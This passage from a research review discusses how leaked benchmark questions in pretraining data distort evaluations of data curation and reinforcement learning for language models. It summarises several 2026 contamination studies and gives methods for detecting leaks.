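The 26.8-point gain from random rewards is an average of eight runs with widely varying results, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded ten points at only three checkpoints. Mid-training used selected, task-focused text, which may have taught the model this type of problem without revealing the test questions.

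The same experiment is evidence against a general loss of plasticity, because longer pretraining made this model much better at learning from good feedback. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, even correct rewards raised the score by only 0.4 points, compared with 79.5 points at the end of pretraining.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question. Leaked questions are a good explanation for the size of the gains on MATH-500, but some gains can occur without them. Whatever the cause, the experiments on new problems show that correct rewards usually matter a great deal, but a researcher who used only Qwen and MATH-500 would conclude that they hardly matter.

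### Planting test questions in pretraining

In two studies from January 2026, researchers deliberately added test questions to the training data, so they knew exactly what test material each model had been trained on. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The set has 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens. At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so one copy made up 0.02% of its training data.

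Including up to ten copies of the test problems in the training data hardly changed the share that the models solved, but including around 100 copies raised it sharply. The models had only memorised the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, its level without contamination.

Loss on the test solutions was more sensitive to leaks than accuracy was. With a single leaked copy, almost every model reached a lower loss than the estimated minimum for clean pretraining with unlimited computation. That minimum is extrapolated from small models, but the leak clearly lowered the loss. Researchers sometimes measure curation by loss because it detects small improvements, but leaks too small to affect accuracy also lower it.

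Schaeffer and colleagues then extended pretraining with fresh text, up to 16 times the standard amount, without adding more copies of the leaked problems. More training lowered test loss for clean models but raised it for contaminated ones, because the leaked problems became a smaller share of their data. This reversal appeared at 32 copies in models with 34 million parameters and at just one copy in models with 93 million.

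Fine-tuning the contaminated models on MATH's separate training set lowered the test loss when pretraining had included fewer than ten copies of the test set. It had no effect at ten copies and raised the loss above ten. Yet on problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The models were learning some mathematics while forgetting memorised solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the test. A developer who saw only the test result could mistake this forgetting for the damage that fine-tuning does to heavily pretrained models.

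### When fine-tuning brings a leak back

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, used larger models and a smaller leak. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with one and four billion, each on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. In the contaminated versions, the first two billion tokens included five copies of the test questions and answers from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems.

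The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test questions appeared in their training data, then fell back. By the end, after 23 billion tokens of clean text, their advantage over the clean models was close to zero. The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' clean training sets, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The advantage returned in almost every case, at between two and four points, because the models had retained the leaked answers even after those answers stopped affecting the scores.

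A gap of this size between one pair of models could be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error on GSM8K is almost four points. The evidence is stronger because the gap reappeared across models and tests. But the researchers trained each version only once, and the original pretraining data for the "clean" Qwen2.5 models may have included some test questions.

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did better, by a smaller margin, on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which were not in the planted data. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general ability. The result on HumanEval, a separate programming test, is stronger evidence for this than the result on GSM-Plus, which consists of edited GSM8K questions.

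These results do not necessarily conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning can make a contaminated model forget the test. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, and the forgetting outweighed the learning only above ten copies. Kocyigit and Yildirim planted five copies and compared contaminated models with clean ones. Fine-tuning can improve both versions and still help the contaminated one more.

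The amount of fine-tuning also seems to matter. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) pretrained two small models, a 150-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa, on Java and Python code that included test examples. They then fine-tuned them to translate, write or summarise code, with up to 100,000 examples per task. After this large-scale fine-tuning, the contaminated models had no statistically significant advantage over clean ones. The leak did raise GPT-2's scores when the researchers used little or no fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, its scores for writing code, measured by overlap with the reference program, rose by 14% to 85%.

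The same researchers tested two much larger models, LLaMA-33B and StarCoder, without fine-tuning them. Both scored higher on examples from their own pretraining data than on altered versions of those examples, but only when the input and its answer had appeared together in that data. Large-scale fine-tuning might remove this advantage too, but the experiment did not test that. The scores are also based on comparing text, not on whether a program works.

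Most curation experiments use a few thousand to a few hundred thousand examples, often fewer than it took to remove the effect of a leak in the code study. Fine-tuning at that scale may be more likely to make a model repeat memorised answers than to overwrite them.

### Longer pretraining can weaken a leak

If the number of leaked copies stays fixed, longer pretraining on fresh text should reduce their effect on the base model's score. A heavily pretrained model is therefore not necessarily more contaminated than a lightly pretrained one. In the backdoor experiments, by contrast, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

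In practice, the number of copies may grow with the training set, since a larger collection of web pages is likely to contain more copies of popular tests. Developers also often add mathematics and code near the end of pretraining, when little fresh text remains to dilute a leak. Wu and colleagues found clear contamination in Qwen2.5 despite its very long pretraining.

Dilution can also create a false plateau. Suppose that between two checkpoints a model learns to solve another 3% of the test questions but forgets the memorised answers to a different 3%. Its score stays the same, so pretraining appears to have stopped helping. Later fine-tuning may bring the forgotten answers back, so the base model's score does not measure how much leaked material the model still holds.

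### How to test whether curation works

Contamination can make curation look less or more effective than it is. Two models fine-tuned from the same base share the same leak, which usually narrows the difference between them. But if one training set resembles the test more closely, it may bring out more memorised answers, as Kocyigit and Yildirim found with the GSM8K training set. Methods such as RDS+ choose examples for this resemblance. On GSM8K, RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 13.4 points for Llama 2 7B. A leak is unlikely to explain most of that lead, because fine-tuning restored only two to four points in the planted-leak experiment.

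The best protection against leaked questions is a test written after the base model's pretraining data was collected, or one with new questions generated by a program. Tests drawn from new competitions have few questions, so their scores are noisy. Generated problems are plentiful but often narrow. For an older test, a team can reword the questions or change the numbers. If the model trained on curated data leads on the original questions but not on the altered ones, its lead probably comes from memorized answers.

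Researchers can detect a leak before the experiment starts by asking the base model to complete partial questions. They should repeat the check after fine-tuning, because the effect of a leak can reappear even if it isn't visible in the base model. A sharp drop in accuracy when the model's answers are sampled randomly is another clue. To recite a memorised solution of 200 tokens, a model has to pick the right token every time, and with a 99% chance at each step it would succeed only 13% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched from always taking the likeliest token to random sampling, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models but only about two in lightly contaminated ones.

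A team needs a deliberately bad training set, such as the same problems with wrong answers, to check whether a test can detect bad data. A random baseline is not enough, because random examples from a good pool are themselves good. If the model gains almost as much from the wrong answers as from the correct ones, the test is a poor measure of data quality. The team should also check that results hold for more than one model family, since Qwen and Llama responded so differently to the same rewards.

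Finally, the starting score should be the best the base model can reach without further training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting the base model with a few worked examples, which takes very little effort. The same standard suits fine-tuning, because otherwise both curated and random data may get credit for teaching a model to use a chat template.
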